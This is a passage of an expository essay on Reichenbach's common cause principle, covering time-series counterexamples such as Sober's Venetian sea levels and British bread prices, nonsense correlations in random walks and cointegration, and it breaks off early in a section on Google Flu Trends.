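# When correlations in training and deployment data fail to reflect underlying causal structure

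## The common cause principle and what would refute it

According to the common cause principle, if two things are correlated, then either one causes the other or both have a common cause that accounts for the correlation. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed it in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, three years after his death. It has since become a working assumption in artificial intelligence, where some researchers who use causal models to study the incentives of AI systems assume that all statistical correlations are ultimately due to causal influences. Philosophers and statisticians are less sure. They have offered counterexamples from data that trend over time, pooled populations, and samples shaped by a selection process, and AI systems learn from all these kinds of data. The dispute is over whether such cases refute the principle or only show people applying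 it to the wrong data.

AI researchers have good reason to want the principle to be true. A machine-learning model learns from correlations, which are enough as long as conditions in use match those in training, but not when somebody acts on the prediction. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not affect the birth rate. Predicting the result of such a change requires knowing the causal structure behind the correlation, and the principle implies that this structure exists. Either storks affect the birth rate, the birth rate affects storks, or something else, such as economic development, affects both. If this held without exception, every dataset would have a causal graph, perhaps with a few unobserved variables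 added, and a researcher could use the graph to work out what an agent has reason to influence. A theorem that sufficiently robust agents must learn a causal model of their environment relies on the same assumption.

### Reichenbach's four conditions

Reichenbach stated the principle for events. Two events A and B are positively correlated when p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B), so that they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose that neither causes the other. Then, Reichenbach claimed, there is an earlier event C, a cause of both, that meets four conditions (the bar means "given"):

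1. p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)
2. p(A and B | not C) = p(A | not C) × p(B | not C)
3. p(A | C) > p(A | not C)
4. p(B | C) > p(B | not C)

The two equations mean that A and B become independent once one knows whether C happened. In Reichenbach's term, C "screens off" A from B. The two inequalities mean that C makes A and B each more likely, as one would expect of a cause.

Reichenbach's own illustration is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading lady and leading man occasionally fall seriously ill, often on the same night, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a version with numbers. The food is bad with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each actor's overall probability of illness is therefore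 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289 of nights. But both fall ill with probability 0.64 when the food is bad and 0.01 when it isn't, so the actual proportion is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.073, about two and a half times as high.

The whole of that gap comes from the food. Given the two screening-off equations, a little algebra shows that

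p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B) = p(C) × p(not C) × [p(A | C) − p(A | not C)] × [p(B | C) − p(B | not C)]

and for the troupe the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441, exactly the difference between 0.073 and 0.0289. This is the sense in which a common cause explains a correlation: the four conditions entail it, and its size depends on how often the cause occurs and how strongly it acts on each effect. They do not settle what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, the probability of bad food is 0.064/0.073, or about 0.88, so roughly one double illness in eight is a coincidence. The principle concerns kinds of event, and a single coincidence is no evidence against it.

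Reichenbach's formulation combines the claim that a common cause exists with the claim that it screens off its effects from each other. San Pedro separates the two in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* and points out that neither implies the other. An argument against screening off may therefore not count against the existence of common causes.

### From events to causal graphs

A single common cause C often does not explain the whole correlation. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, Frank Arntzenius imagines two unrelated commuters who normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington, but sometimes wait for the next one if the train is full or has no diner car. Their choices are correlated. Knowing that the train is full does not remove the correlation, because the diner car still affects both choices.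 One has to know both whether the train is full and whether it has a diner car. The general form of the principle therefore allows for a set of causes, and it applies to variables. Two variables X and Y are dependent if p(X = x and Y = y) differs from p(X = x) × p(Y = y) for some values x and y. If X and Y are dependent and neither causes the other, then there is a set of variables, each a cause of both, such that X and Y are independent given the values of the whole set.

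AI researchers mostly work with a descendant of this principle, which applies to causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y directly, by a route that does not pass through any other variable in the diagram. Following the arrows never leads back to the start. The troupe's graph has arrows from bad food to each actor's illness. Add a broken restaurant refrigerator as a cause of bad food, and suppose that the company cancels the show when the leading lady is ill or when snow closes the road:

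refrigerator → food → leading man ill

food → leading lady ill → show cancelled ← snow

Such a diagram is causal because it is used to predict the effects of interventions, which are outside changes to how a variable gets its value. Suppose a rival slips the leading lady an emetic, written in the standard notation as do(lady = ill). The emetic overrides the usual causes of her illness, so we delete the arrow from food to her and leave the rest of the graph alone. The leading man is ill with probability 0.073/0.17, or about 0.43, on nights when she happens to be ill, but his probability stays at the ordinary 0.17 on nights when the rival made her ill.

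The causal Markov condition connects the graph to the probabilities by requiring that each variable, given its direct causes, be independent of everything that is not its effect. For example, once we know whether the food was bad, knowing about the refrigerator or the leading lady's health doesn't help us predict the leading man's health. The probability of any full combination of values is therefore the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, and an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's factor.

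Another version is purely graphical and uses a test called d-separation. The test covers every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable is a collider on a path if two of the path's arrows point into it, as the cancelled show is on the path from the leading lady to the snow. Knowing a variable's value blocks a path through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider blocks the path until its value, or the value of one of its effects, is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given the known values. For instance, the leading man's illness and the snow are independent in general, dependent among cancelled shows, and independent again among cancelled shows where the food was good.

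Colliders thus behave in the opposite way to common causes. Illness and snow are independent, but they are correlated among cancelled shows, because if there was no snow, the leading lady must have been ill. According to *As Time Goes By*, a paper on Reichenbach's theory of time, he added a "No Fatalism Principle", which forbids explaining an association by its effects, to protect his account from associations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that the chain X → Y → Z, its reverse, and the common cause X ← Y → Z all imply the same pattern of independences, whereas X → Y ← Z implies a different one. Many algorithms for recovering a graph from data therefore search for colliders.

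Such algorithms usually need further assumptions. One is causal sufficiency, which means that the variable set includes every common cause of its members. A table that records both actors' illnesses but has no column for food is not causally sufficient, and someone who applied the Markov condition to it would wrongly conclude that the illnesses are independent. Another assumption is faithfulness, which means that the probabilities contain no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies. A gene that codes for a protein and also suppresses a second gene for the same protein can violate faithfulness, because the two effects can cancel and leave no correlation between the gene and the protein. The common cause principle does not depend on faithfulness, since it covers only inferences from correlation to causation.

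### Why the Markov condition does not prove the principle

The causal Markov condition implies the common cause principle. If X and Y are dependent, at least one path between them must be open when no variables are conditioned on. Only colliders block a path in that case, so this path has no collider. Along the path from X to Y, the arrows can switch once from pointing towards X to pointing towards Y, but they can never switch the other way, because the variable where they did so would be a collider. So either all the arrows point towards Y and X causes Y, or they all point towards X and Y causes X, or they switch at some variable Z, which causes both. When neither X nor Y causes the other, the set of all their common causes also screens X off from Y. Proving this takes more care, because a common cause on one path can be a collider on another.

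The Markov condition also has a proof, which might seem to support the common cause principle. Verma and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the theory of causal graphs, proved in 1991 that the condition holds whenever each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. The error terms represent everything the graph leaves out, such as the state of each actor's stomach.

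Schölkopf and colleagues use the common cause principle to explain why the error terms should be independent. If the error terms were dependent, they would need a common cause that the graph has left out, so the model would lack causal sufficiency. This is a good reason for anyone who already accepts the principle, but it is circular as an argument for the principle. That is why the 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the idea that the Markov condition could justify the common cause principle.

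Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines offer better support. They treat the Markov condition as an empirical assumption and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on probabilistic causation, point to the many systems that satisfy it and to randomised trials. When a coin toss decides who gets a drug, nothing about the patients influences the treatment. If recovery is then correlated with treatment, doctors conclude that the drug works. That conclusion depends on the assumption that causally unconnected things are statistically independent, so anyone who rejects the principle altogether needs another reason to trust drug trials.

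Arntzenius gives a physical reason to expect error terms to be independent. Once two processes have separated in space, the microscopic disturbances that act on one are very nearly independent of those that act on the other, so two people who share a meal still digest it independently. This reasoning covers a great many cases, but not a flock of birds that holds together without a leader. The birds' movements are correlated, and nothing simpler than a huge collection of prior influences would screen them off. Arntzenius concludes that the truth of common cause principles is "approximate and derivative, not fundamental". That seems right, and it should make AI researchers a little uneasy, because the argument applies to physical quantities in separate places and does not extend to whatever columns a dataset happens to have.

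### What would count as a failure

A counterexample to the principle would be two correlated things that don't cause each other and have no common cause that accounts for the correlation. The absence of a common cause is very hard to establish. In *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó showed that any classical probability model can be enlarged so that each correlation in a given finite set has an event that meets Reichenbach's four conditions. A defender can therefore always reply that the common cause is hidden. Refuting the principle requires adding to the four conditions, for example by requiring that a common cause happened where it could have influenced both effects. San Pedro grants that it is fair to suspect many of the added events of having no physical meaning, but thinks the suspicion can be answered. For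 work on AI, a common cause is useful only if somebody could in principle intervene on it or if knowing it helps predict how the correlation will change in deployment, so a natural requirement would be that it meet at least one of these conditions.

It also matters whether the principle is a conceptual truth about causation or an empirical generalisation about the world. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory where, once a process has started, pure chance determines whether it makes a chemical. It does so with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. The two therefore occur together with probability 0.8, where independence would give 0.64, so the start of the process does not screen one off from the other. Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This is a fair defence of the principle as an empirical generalisation, which is all that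 people who work with data need, but it does not defend the principle as a conceptual truth.

Someone who reports that the principle has failed on a dataset may be describing one of three situations. There may be a true probabilistic dependence with no causal source, which is the only one of the three that would refute Reichenbach. There may be a dependence that has a causal source but misleads about interventions, and a better statistical test will not help with that. Or the sample may show a correlation that reflects no dependence in the underlying probabilities, which needs no causal explanation because a better test would remove it.

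The strongest candidates for a dependence with no causal source come from physics. If two particles are in the entangled "singlet" state, measurements of their spins in the same direction always give opposite results, however far apart the particles are. Given some very plausible assumptions, no earlier state of the pair can screen off all the correlations between such measurements. *On modifications of Reichenbach's principle of common cause* (2013) defines the existence of a common cause separately from the screening-off condition, which makes it possible to reject one and keep the other. Conservation laws raise a similar problem. If a 2 kg brick breaks at random into two pieces, one piece weighs 1.2 kg if and only if the other weighs 0.8 kg, and no earlier event screens this off unless it already determined the break. Laws of coexistence relate quantities without any passage of time. In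 electromagnetism, for example, the electric flux through a closed surface always matches the charge inside. These cases are unlikely to matter for data such as hospital records, because classical physics contains no processes that are random in the way the brick example requires, and the other cases involve measurements of particles and fields.

Overlapping variables turn up in ordinary tables. Take three independent quantities X, Y and Z, and record only the sums U = X + Y and W = Y + Z. U and W are dependent (if the three quantities have equal variances, the correlation is 0.5), yet neither causes the other. They share a part, as "wages plus rent" and "rent plus dividends" would in a table of incomes. The shared part acts like a common cause here, since U and W are independent given Y. Arntzenius gives a harder example. Let A and B be independent, each of them 1 or −1 with equal probability,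 and record D = A + B and E = A − B. Exactly one of D and E is always zero, so they are dependent, and knowing A alone or B alone does not remove the dependence. Restricting the principle to distinct quantities would not clearly exclude this case, because A is half of D + E and B is half of D − E, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other. People usually know which columns overlap in a handmade table, but they have no list of overlaps for pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues call the discovery of proper causal variables in raw data a central problem for the field, since most work on causality takes the variables as given.

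Dependences that have a causal source but mislead about interventions are far more common, and they don't refute the principle. In the troupe example, the leading lady's illness is a good predictor of the leading man's, but making her ill would not affect him. A model trained on the troupe's records would predict well until the two actors began to eat at different restaurants. After that distribution shift, the correlation would disappear, even though each actor fell ill as often as before. The causal source also need not be a common cause. In a file that contains only cancelled shows, illness and snow are correlated because either can cause a cancellation. Viewed alone, the file seems to refute the principle, since neither causes the other and they have no common cause, but the causal graph accounts for the correlation once it includes selection as a collider.

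A correlation in a sample may also reflect no dependence at all. Sometimes it arises by chance, and anyone who tests thousands of pairs of variables will find some correlations of this kind. Collecting more data usually removes them, but it doesn't help when the usual statistics rest on a false assumption about how the data arose. San Pedro reports the economist Kevin Hoover's distinction between associations, which belong to a sample, and correlations, which belong to the probability model behind it. To infer a correlation from an association, people normally assume that their observations are independent draws from a stable distribution. Yearly measurements of something that changes slowly violate this assumption. The best-known counterexample to the common cause principle, Elliott Sober's pairing of British bread prices with Venetian sea levels, consists of two such series.

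## Correlation from shared trends in Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with higher sea levels also tend to have higher bread prices. The philosopher Elliott Sober first used this pair against the common cause principle in 1987. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause*, Sober (2001) argues more generally that any two causally independent quantities that keep rising, either by a fixed rule or only on average, will be correlated.

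1. Above-average sea levels in Venice are correlated with above-average bread prices in Britain.
2. Neither causes the other.
3. They have no common cause, because each rises for reasons of its own.
4. According to the common cause principle, correlated things either cause one another or have a common cause.
5. Therefore the principle is false.

Sober supports the first premise with illustrative figures for eight years, which San Pedro reprints:

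| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

Sea level and bread price are both below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. In a year picked at random from the eight, each is above average with probability 1/2, and both are above average together with probability 1/2. If they were independent, that joint probability would be 1/4. Their correlation coefficient, which can range from −1 to 1, is 0.99.

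Few people would dispute the second premise, and the third is a stipulation. One could object that economic growth affects both quantities, but Sober needs only the possibility of such a pair, and another would be easy to find if bread prices and sea levels were connected. San Pedro lists three explanations that Sober considers for the correlation. The stipulation rules out a hidden common cause. An unrepresentative sample also fails as an explanation, because the correlation would persist in a longer record. Sober accepts the remaining explanation, that the data mix populations with different causal structures and different probabilities. He counts this as a failure of the principle because it involves no common cause.

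### Nonsense correlations

Statisticians had long known about such cases. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, and their correlation over those 46 years was 0.95. For independent yearly values of two unrelated quantities, the usual formula gives chance correlations a standard deviation of 1/√46, or about 0.15, which would make a value of 0.95 practically impossible. Yule imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science, but thought most people would agree that the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense". He also refused to treat time itself as a cause. He considered the correlation a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record, and thought the usual formula badly underestimated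 how often such flukes occur.

The formula assumes that any observation is equally likely to come from any part of the population, and that one observation gives no information about the next. Neither assumption holds for quantities that change slowly. Yule illustrated the problem with two sine waves a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation over a whole period is zero, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 if both are moving in the same direction and close to −1 if they aren't. Correlations from short samples are therefore most often near 1 or −1, the values furthest from the true correlation of zero.

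Yule also looked at running totals of random numbers, because real series are not sine waves. If the first of ten independent random numbers is 1,000 units above the average of the ten, the other nine will be, on average, 111 units below that average, with no trend among them. If the ten values are running totals instead, their expected values fall steadily from 1,000 units above the average to 579 below. A sample of running totals therefore tends to slope up or down, and two sloping samples are correlated, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't.

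A series of running totals like this, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step, is called a random walk. The correlation between two independent random walks does not shrink towards zero as they get longer. *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) derives a formula for the variance of the correlation in the limit of very long walks and evaluates it numerically as 0.240522, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.49. For comparison, the correlation between two sets of 10,000 independent observations has a standard deviation of 0.01. When Ernst and colleagues simulated pairs of walks with 10,000 steps each, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

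The reason is that long random walks look like short ones. After n steps, a walk has typically moved a distance proportional to √n. If we shrink a graph of a 10,000-step walk a hundredfold horizontally and tenfold vertically, it becomes statistically very similar to a graph of a 100-step walk. The correlation coefficient doesn't depend on the units of measurement, so it has nearly the same distribution in both cases. As the record grows, new and larger swings appear as fast as the old ones average out. Yule's view that the correlation is a fluke that more data would remove is therefore right for sine waves but wrong for random walks. Significance tests even get worse with more data. Ernst and colleagues cite a 1986 result by the econometrician Peter Phillips that the standard test statistics grow without limit as the series lengthen.

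Distance correlation, a more sensitive measure of dependence, doesn't help either. Its population value is zero if and only if two variables are independent, so it can detect relationships that the ordinary correlation coefficient misses. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) simulated 2,000 pairs of independent walks with 5,000 steps each. The average distance correlation was 0.500 between the walks but only 0.025 between their steps. Zhu and Xie also proved that a common significance test, which shuffles the time labels of one series and recalculates the measure, will almost always reject independence if the walks are long enough. Shuffling destroys the slow movement that produced the high value, so the shuffled series aren't a valid comparison.

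These walks have no preferred direction, so their correlations are negative as often as positive. Sober's quantities rise on average, which makes the problem more severe, and he was right that a longer record would not remove the correlation. If the steps of both walks have a positive mean, the trend grows in proportion to n while the random wandering grows only in proportion to √n, so the trend eventually dominates and the correlation approaches 1.

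### Differencing, detrending and cointegration

Ernst and colleagues point out that the correlation between the steps of two independent walks tends to zero, unlike the correlation between the walks themselves. This suggests differencing, which means replacing each value by its change since the previous one. In Sober's table, the yearly changes in sea level are 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, and those in the bread price are 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 4, 1. Their correlation is 0.47, but it depends entirely on a single year, when the one large rise in sea level coincided with one of the three large rises in the bread price. Chance alone would produce such a match three times in seven.

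Detrending means fitting a line to each series and keeping only the deviations from it. For Sober's figures, it lowers the correlation from 0.99 to 0.63, which is not statistically significant with eight observations. Whether to detrend or difference depends on where the trend comes from. Detrending suits a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed line, while differencing suits a random walk, whose apparent trend is only an accumulation of chance steps. Subtracting a line from a random walk leaves slow swings that can produce nonsense correlations of their own. Sometimes one round of differencing is not enough. Yule also examined running totals of running totals, which have much stronger trends, and differencing such a series once still leaves a random walk.

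Differencing can also hide a real causal connection. Weinberger, in *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models*, discusses an example from the economist Kevin Hoover in which a drunk leaves a bar and wanders at random, while a worried friend follows at a distance and speeds up whenever the gap gets too large. The friend's movement in each step is given by

change in friend's position = −γ × (friend's last position − α − β × drunk's last position) + random error

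where the bracket measures how far the friend was from the intended position, and γ is the fraction of that error that the friend corrects in one step. If γ is 0.3 and the friend has fallen ten metres too far behind, the friend makes up three of them in the next step. The drunk plainly influences the friend. But the friend reacts only to where the drunk was a moment ago, so their movements within the same step are uncorrelated, and someone who compared only those movements would conclude that the two were strangers.

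The positions show the connection, because the two never drift far apart. Economists call this cointegration. A series is stationary if its mean and variance stay constant and the relationship between any two of its values depends only on the time between them. Two nonstationary series are cointegrated if some linear combination of them is stationary, which here is the gap between the drunk and the friend. *Cointegration vs correlation* explains that this happens when the series share a random trend that the combination cancels out. Two independent random walks have no such combination, so cointegration is evidence of a connection, while a high correlation is not. According to Castle and Hendry, in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, Granger discovered the concept while trying to refute Hendry's criticism of his work on nonsense regressions.

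Shared trends can reflect a real connection, even when one of the quantities is sea level. Johansen (2010), in *The analysis of nonstationary time series using regression, correlation and cointegration*, applied a cointegration model to yearly temperatures and sea levels, where there is good physical reason to expect a link because water expands as it warms. But cointegration can't distinguish connected from unconnected quantities when both rise along fixed straight lines, because some combination of them will always cancel the trends. In Sober's table, for example, the bread price minus 1.84 times the sea level has no linear trend. Cointegration is informative only when the trends come from accumulated chance, as for the drunk, and Sober's argument also covers quantities that rise by a fixed rule. For those, the appropriate test is whether the deviations from the two lines are related.

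### Whether the correlation is a probabilistic dependence

Hoover rejects Sober's first premise because he regards the pattern in the table as only an association in the sample, not a correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2020 entry on the principle illustrates this with an urn. We can estimate the proportion of black balls from repeated draws because one draw doesn't affect the next and the contents stay the same. Yearly sea levels don't meet these conditions, since a high level this year makes a high level next year very likely. The frequencies in Sober's table therefore don't estimate any underlying probabilities. Weinberger agrees, and adds that economists would model both series as random walks or something similar, take differences, and presumably find that changes in sea level give no information about changes in bread price.

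San Pedro is not convinced, because he sees no reason why a single probability model could not describe the eight years. For support he cites the philosopher Daniel Steel, who used a theorem about mixed distributions. Suppose that high seas and expensive bread are independent within each of two equally long periods, and that each has probability 0.1 in the early period and 0.9 in the later one. In the pooled data each has probability 0.5, but they occur together with probability (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41 instead of the 0.25 expected under independence. The excess of 0.16 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, the formula for Reichenbach's theatre troupe with the period in place of the tainted food. It would be zero if either probability were the same in both periods. According to San Pedro, Steel concludes that the principle cannot be applied to nonstationary data, but that Sober's correlation is still genuine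 and the counterexample stands.

Hoover and Steel seem to disagree because they have different probabilities in mind. Zhu and Xie distinguish the two when they explain their result. One is the probability of what would happen if the whole history ran again, and across such reruns the sea level in year 7 is independent of the bread price in year 7. The other is the probability of what we would find by picking a moment at random from the actual history. Sea level and bread price can be strongly dependent in this second sense even if the processes behind them are independent.

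Neither probability gives Sober a correlation without a common cause. Across reruns, there is no correlation. In the random draw there is one, but the draw itself accounts for it, since a single draw determines both which sea level and which bread price we read. Zhu and Xie note that the dependence would disappear if a separate moment were drawn for each series, as we would expect of a common cause. The draw causes the readings and not the sea level or bread price themselves, but the correlation is also a property of the readings.

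Sober's example still fails if we take probabilities to be frequencies over time, on the grounds that history runs only once and probabilities across reruns are a fiction. Reichenbach had some sympathy with this view, since he interpreted probabilities as frequencies in a long series. If both quantities rise forever, each will eventually stay above any fixed mark, so the long-run frequencies of "high sea", "expensive bread" and both together will all be 1. Since 1 = 1 × 1, they are independent. To keep the correlation, Sober has to raise the mark with the average as the record grows, and then "above average" no longer refers to the same kind of event throughout.

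### Adding the year, or looking at the chances of change

San Pedro instead accepts the correlation and tries to supply the missing common cause by enlarging the probability model, as the theorem of Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó allows. For Sober's table, San Pedro adds the event "later than the average year". Given this event, high sea level and expensive bread each have probability 1, so both together have probability 1 × 1 = 1. In the earlier years all three probabilities are zero. The event therefore screens off the correlation and makes each effect more likely, as Reichenbach required.

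San Pedro admits that he can't see how a late year could be a cause, but he hopes, "quite optimistically," that some other enlargement of the model contains an event with a proper causal interpretation. A second difficulty comes from how the example is divided up. Knowing that the year was late screens off above-average sea levels from above-average bread prices, but it leaves the quantities themselves correlated. Both continue to rise within years 5 to 8, and relative to their averages for those four years, both are low in the first two and high in the last two. Only conditioning on the exact year removes the correlation completely, and it does so trivially in this table because each year has just one sea level and one bread price.

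Alternatively, he suggests that the correlation may not need a causal explanation. Reichenbach wanted to explain improbable coincidences, but if two quantities both rise throughout, their high values are certain to coincide. San Pedro calls such correlations "purely formal" and thinks that failing to find a physically meaningful common cause is a sign of them. This inference is risky because the researcher may have missed a common cause, so a correlation should count as purely formal only if there is independent evidence, such as the absence of any relationship between the yearly changes.

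Even if the year is not a cause, it is worth including in the model because it helps predict when the correlation will end. If bread prices and sea levels are correlated only because both rise over time, the correlation should fail as soon as bread prices stop rising or engineers hold back the sea. Someone who believed the two had a real common cause would expect the correlation to survive at least some of these changes.

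In his earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Frank Arntzenius suggests changing the principle instead of the data. He would apply it to transition chances, the probabilities with which earlier values of a quantity lead to later ones. Suppose that bread costs 10 this year and will go up by either 1 or 4, with probabilities that depend only on the current price. Once we know the current price, next year's sea level doesn't help us predict next year's bread price. Applied this way, the principle requires two quantities to be independent given everything their transition chances depend on, and Sober's quantities are. They are correlated across years only because they develop according to similar laws.

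This version still implies a common cause where it should. Even given this year's prices of bread and milk, for example, next year's would be correlated, because a rise in fuel prices would push up both. The principle correctly implies that the list of relevant quantities is incomplete until it includes fuel prices. It is hard to apply, however, because researchers can't observe transition chances directly and have to infer them from data. If those chances depend on the last two harvests as well as the current price, a researcher who leaves out the harvests may find a leftover correlation and wrongly look for a common cause.

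This revised principle also differs from Reichenbach's. In *The common cause principle*, from 1992, Arntzenius remarks that the current bread price and the current water level together would screen off their later values from each other, but that nobody would naturally call this pair a common cause. Each affects only its own later values. Under the revised principle, earlier conditions screen off later correlations but need not include a common cause.

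### The theatre troupe as a time series

Defending the principle by excluding time-series data may exclude too much. The 2020 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point with Reichenbach's own example of a troupe of actors. An actor who is ill today is more likely than usual to be ill tomorrow, and one who has recovered may be immune to the same infection later, so the troupe's nightly records are not independent draws either. If this disqualifies them, many of the standard examples that seemed to support the principle must be discarded along with the counterexamples, which would leave the principle with little value.

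The defence doesn't need independent draws, provided that the samples are long and the effects of serial dependence die out. In a simple case, each value in a series is ρ times the previous value plus a new random shock. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, and every shock has a permanent effect. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the effect of each shock fades, and the series keeps returning to its mean. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) restates the well-known result that the sample correlation between two independent series of this second kind is approximately normal around zero in long samples. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, studied the continuous-time equivalent, including pairs that are correlated, and proved that the sample correlation approaches the true one.

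They may take a long time to do so. If both series have the same ρ, a standard approximation for the standard deviation of the correlation between n pairs of values is

√[(1 + ρ²) / ((1 − ρ²) × n)]

With 1,000 observations, this is about 0.03 for independent draws, 0.10 for ρ = 0.9, and 0.32 for ρ = 0.99. The last figure is not far below the 0.49 for random walks. In theory, series whose shocks fade are sharply distinct from series whose shocks don't, but it is often hard to tell them apart in a dataset of ordinary size.

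If an illness lasts a few days, the troupe only needs a longer tour to establish the correlation. Immunity is more of a problem because it can last. If the two actors always eat at different restaurants, and each is ill with probability 0.30 per night in the first half of the tour and, having built up some immunity, 0.04 in the second, then each is ill on 17% of nights overall, as in the original example. Both are ill on (0.09 + 0.0016)/2 = 4.6% of nights, compared with 2.9% under independence. Their illnesses are correlated because both actors' illness rates fall during the tour, just as Venetian sea levels and British bread prices are correlated because both rose over time.

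The remedy is to compare nights from the same part of the tour. The correlation would then vanish in this imaginary case, but it would remain if the actors shared tainted food. The troupe can therefore still serve as an example supporting the principle, as long as its records pass this check, which Sober's table fails. The defence does exclude direct inference from levels that drift or trend. This is a real loss for economists and climate scientists, although cointegration and similar methods recover part of it.

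In *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, the philosopher Julian Reiss (2007) finds problems with attempts to show that Sober's case doesn't conflict with the principle, and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. According to Weinberger, Reiss objects that Hoover's reply severely limits the variables to which the causal Markov condition applies and makes causal inference depend too much on what statisticians have already done to the data. Weinberger answers that this division of labour is acceptable because the condition is needed to identify which probabilistic relationships have a causal interpretation. For that purpose, it is enough that causally unconnected variables carry no information about each other, and statisticians can decide whether variables carry such information.

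Taken literally, this answer is too strong. Weinberger himself grants that sea level is informative about the level of bread prices. A historian who found an undated Venetian tide record could make a reasonable guess at what bread cost in Britain at the time. The answer is true only for people who already know the date, or who look at changes instead of levels. The condition therefore depends on what else is in the dataset, and removing the dates from a table before analysing it removes the one column that would have explained the correlation.

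### Weaker principles

Sober maintains that these efforts to save the principle fail. He grants that one of them suggests a weaker principle that the bread and water example does not contradict, but he argues from evolutionary biology that this principle is also mistaken. Biologists distinguish homology, similarity inherited from a common ancestor, from homoplasy, similarity that evolved separately. The bones in a human arm and a bat's wing are homologous, while the streamlined shapes of dolphins and sharks are a homoplasy, because each lineage acquired its shape independently under similar pressures. Two lineages can therefore resemble each other in many respects without having inherited any of these resemblances from a common ancestor.

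Homoplasy, the independent evolution of similar traits, is a harder case than sea levels and bread prices because the comparison runs across a list of traits, which has no trend to subtract. A defender of Reichenbach's principle could say that dolphins and sharks do have a common cause, the resistance of water to a moving body. But this is a law that applies separately in each lineage, whereas Reichenbach meant an event in their shared past. The defender can still fairly reply that similar environments may have common causes, which would have to be ruled out before homoplasy could count as a refutation.

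Sober thinks the common cause principle contains a truth about evidence, which the Likelihood Principle captures better. Under this principle, an observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first makes it more probable. The streamlined shape of dolphins and sharks is weak evidence of common ancestry, since selection would probably have produced it anyway. A shared trait that is useless to both species would be much stronger evidence, because two lineages would be unlikely to evolve it independently.

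The same reasoning works well for trends. If two quantities are known to rise, a correlation of 0.99 between their levels is nearly as probable without a causal connection as with one, so it is hardly evidence of one. If bread prices also dipped in every year that the sea level did, that would be very improbable without a connection, and Sober's stipulation that there is none would be hard to believe. This explains why differencing is useful but does not make it compulsory. It also gives a better account of the drunk and the friend, who stay closer together than two independent walkers would. The drawback is that researchers can calculate likelihoods only from hypotheses detailed enough to yield probabilities, whereas Reichenbach's principle was supposed to let them infer that there was a cause to look for before they had any such hypothesis.

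Reiss stays closer to the original principle. He proposes a version that avoids the known counterexamples and is explicitly a fallible principle about evidence. A correlation gives a researcher a reason to suspect a causal connection, but the reason can turn out to be a bad one. Careful scientists probably already use the principle this way, and it doesn't require Venetian sea levels and British bread prices to be causally connected. Because it gives up the claim that correlations always have causal sources, it can guide a search for causes but can't serve as a premise in a proof that needs every dependence in the data to come from a causal graph.

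## Google Flu Trends and search terms that followed the season

Sea levels and bread prices are correlated because both rise. Many other pairs of quantities are correlated because both go up and down once a year. Google found one such pair, influenza and searches for high-school basketball, when it built a system to track flu. The system, Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008 and used search data to estimate flu levels in the United States. The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects doctors' reports of the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness and publishes them one to two weeks late. Google's estimates took about a day.

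### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with weekly counts for 50 million of the most common searches in the United States. For each search they fitted the equation

logit(I) = c + α × logit(Q) + error

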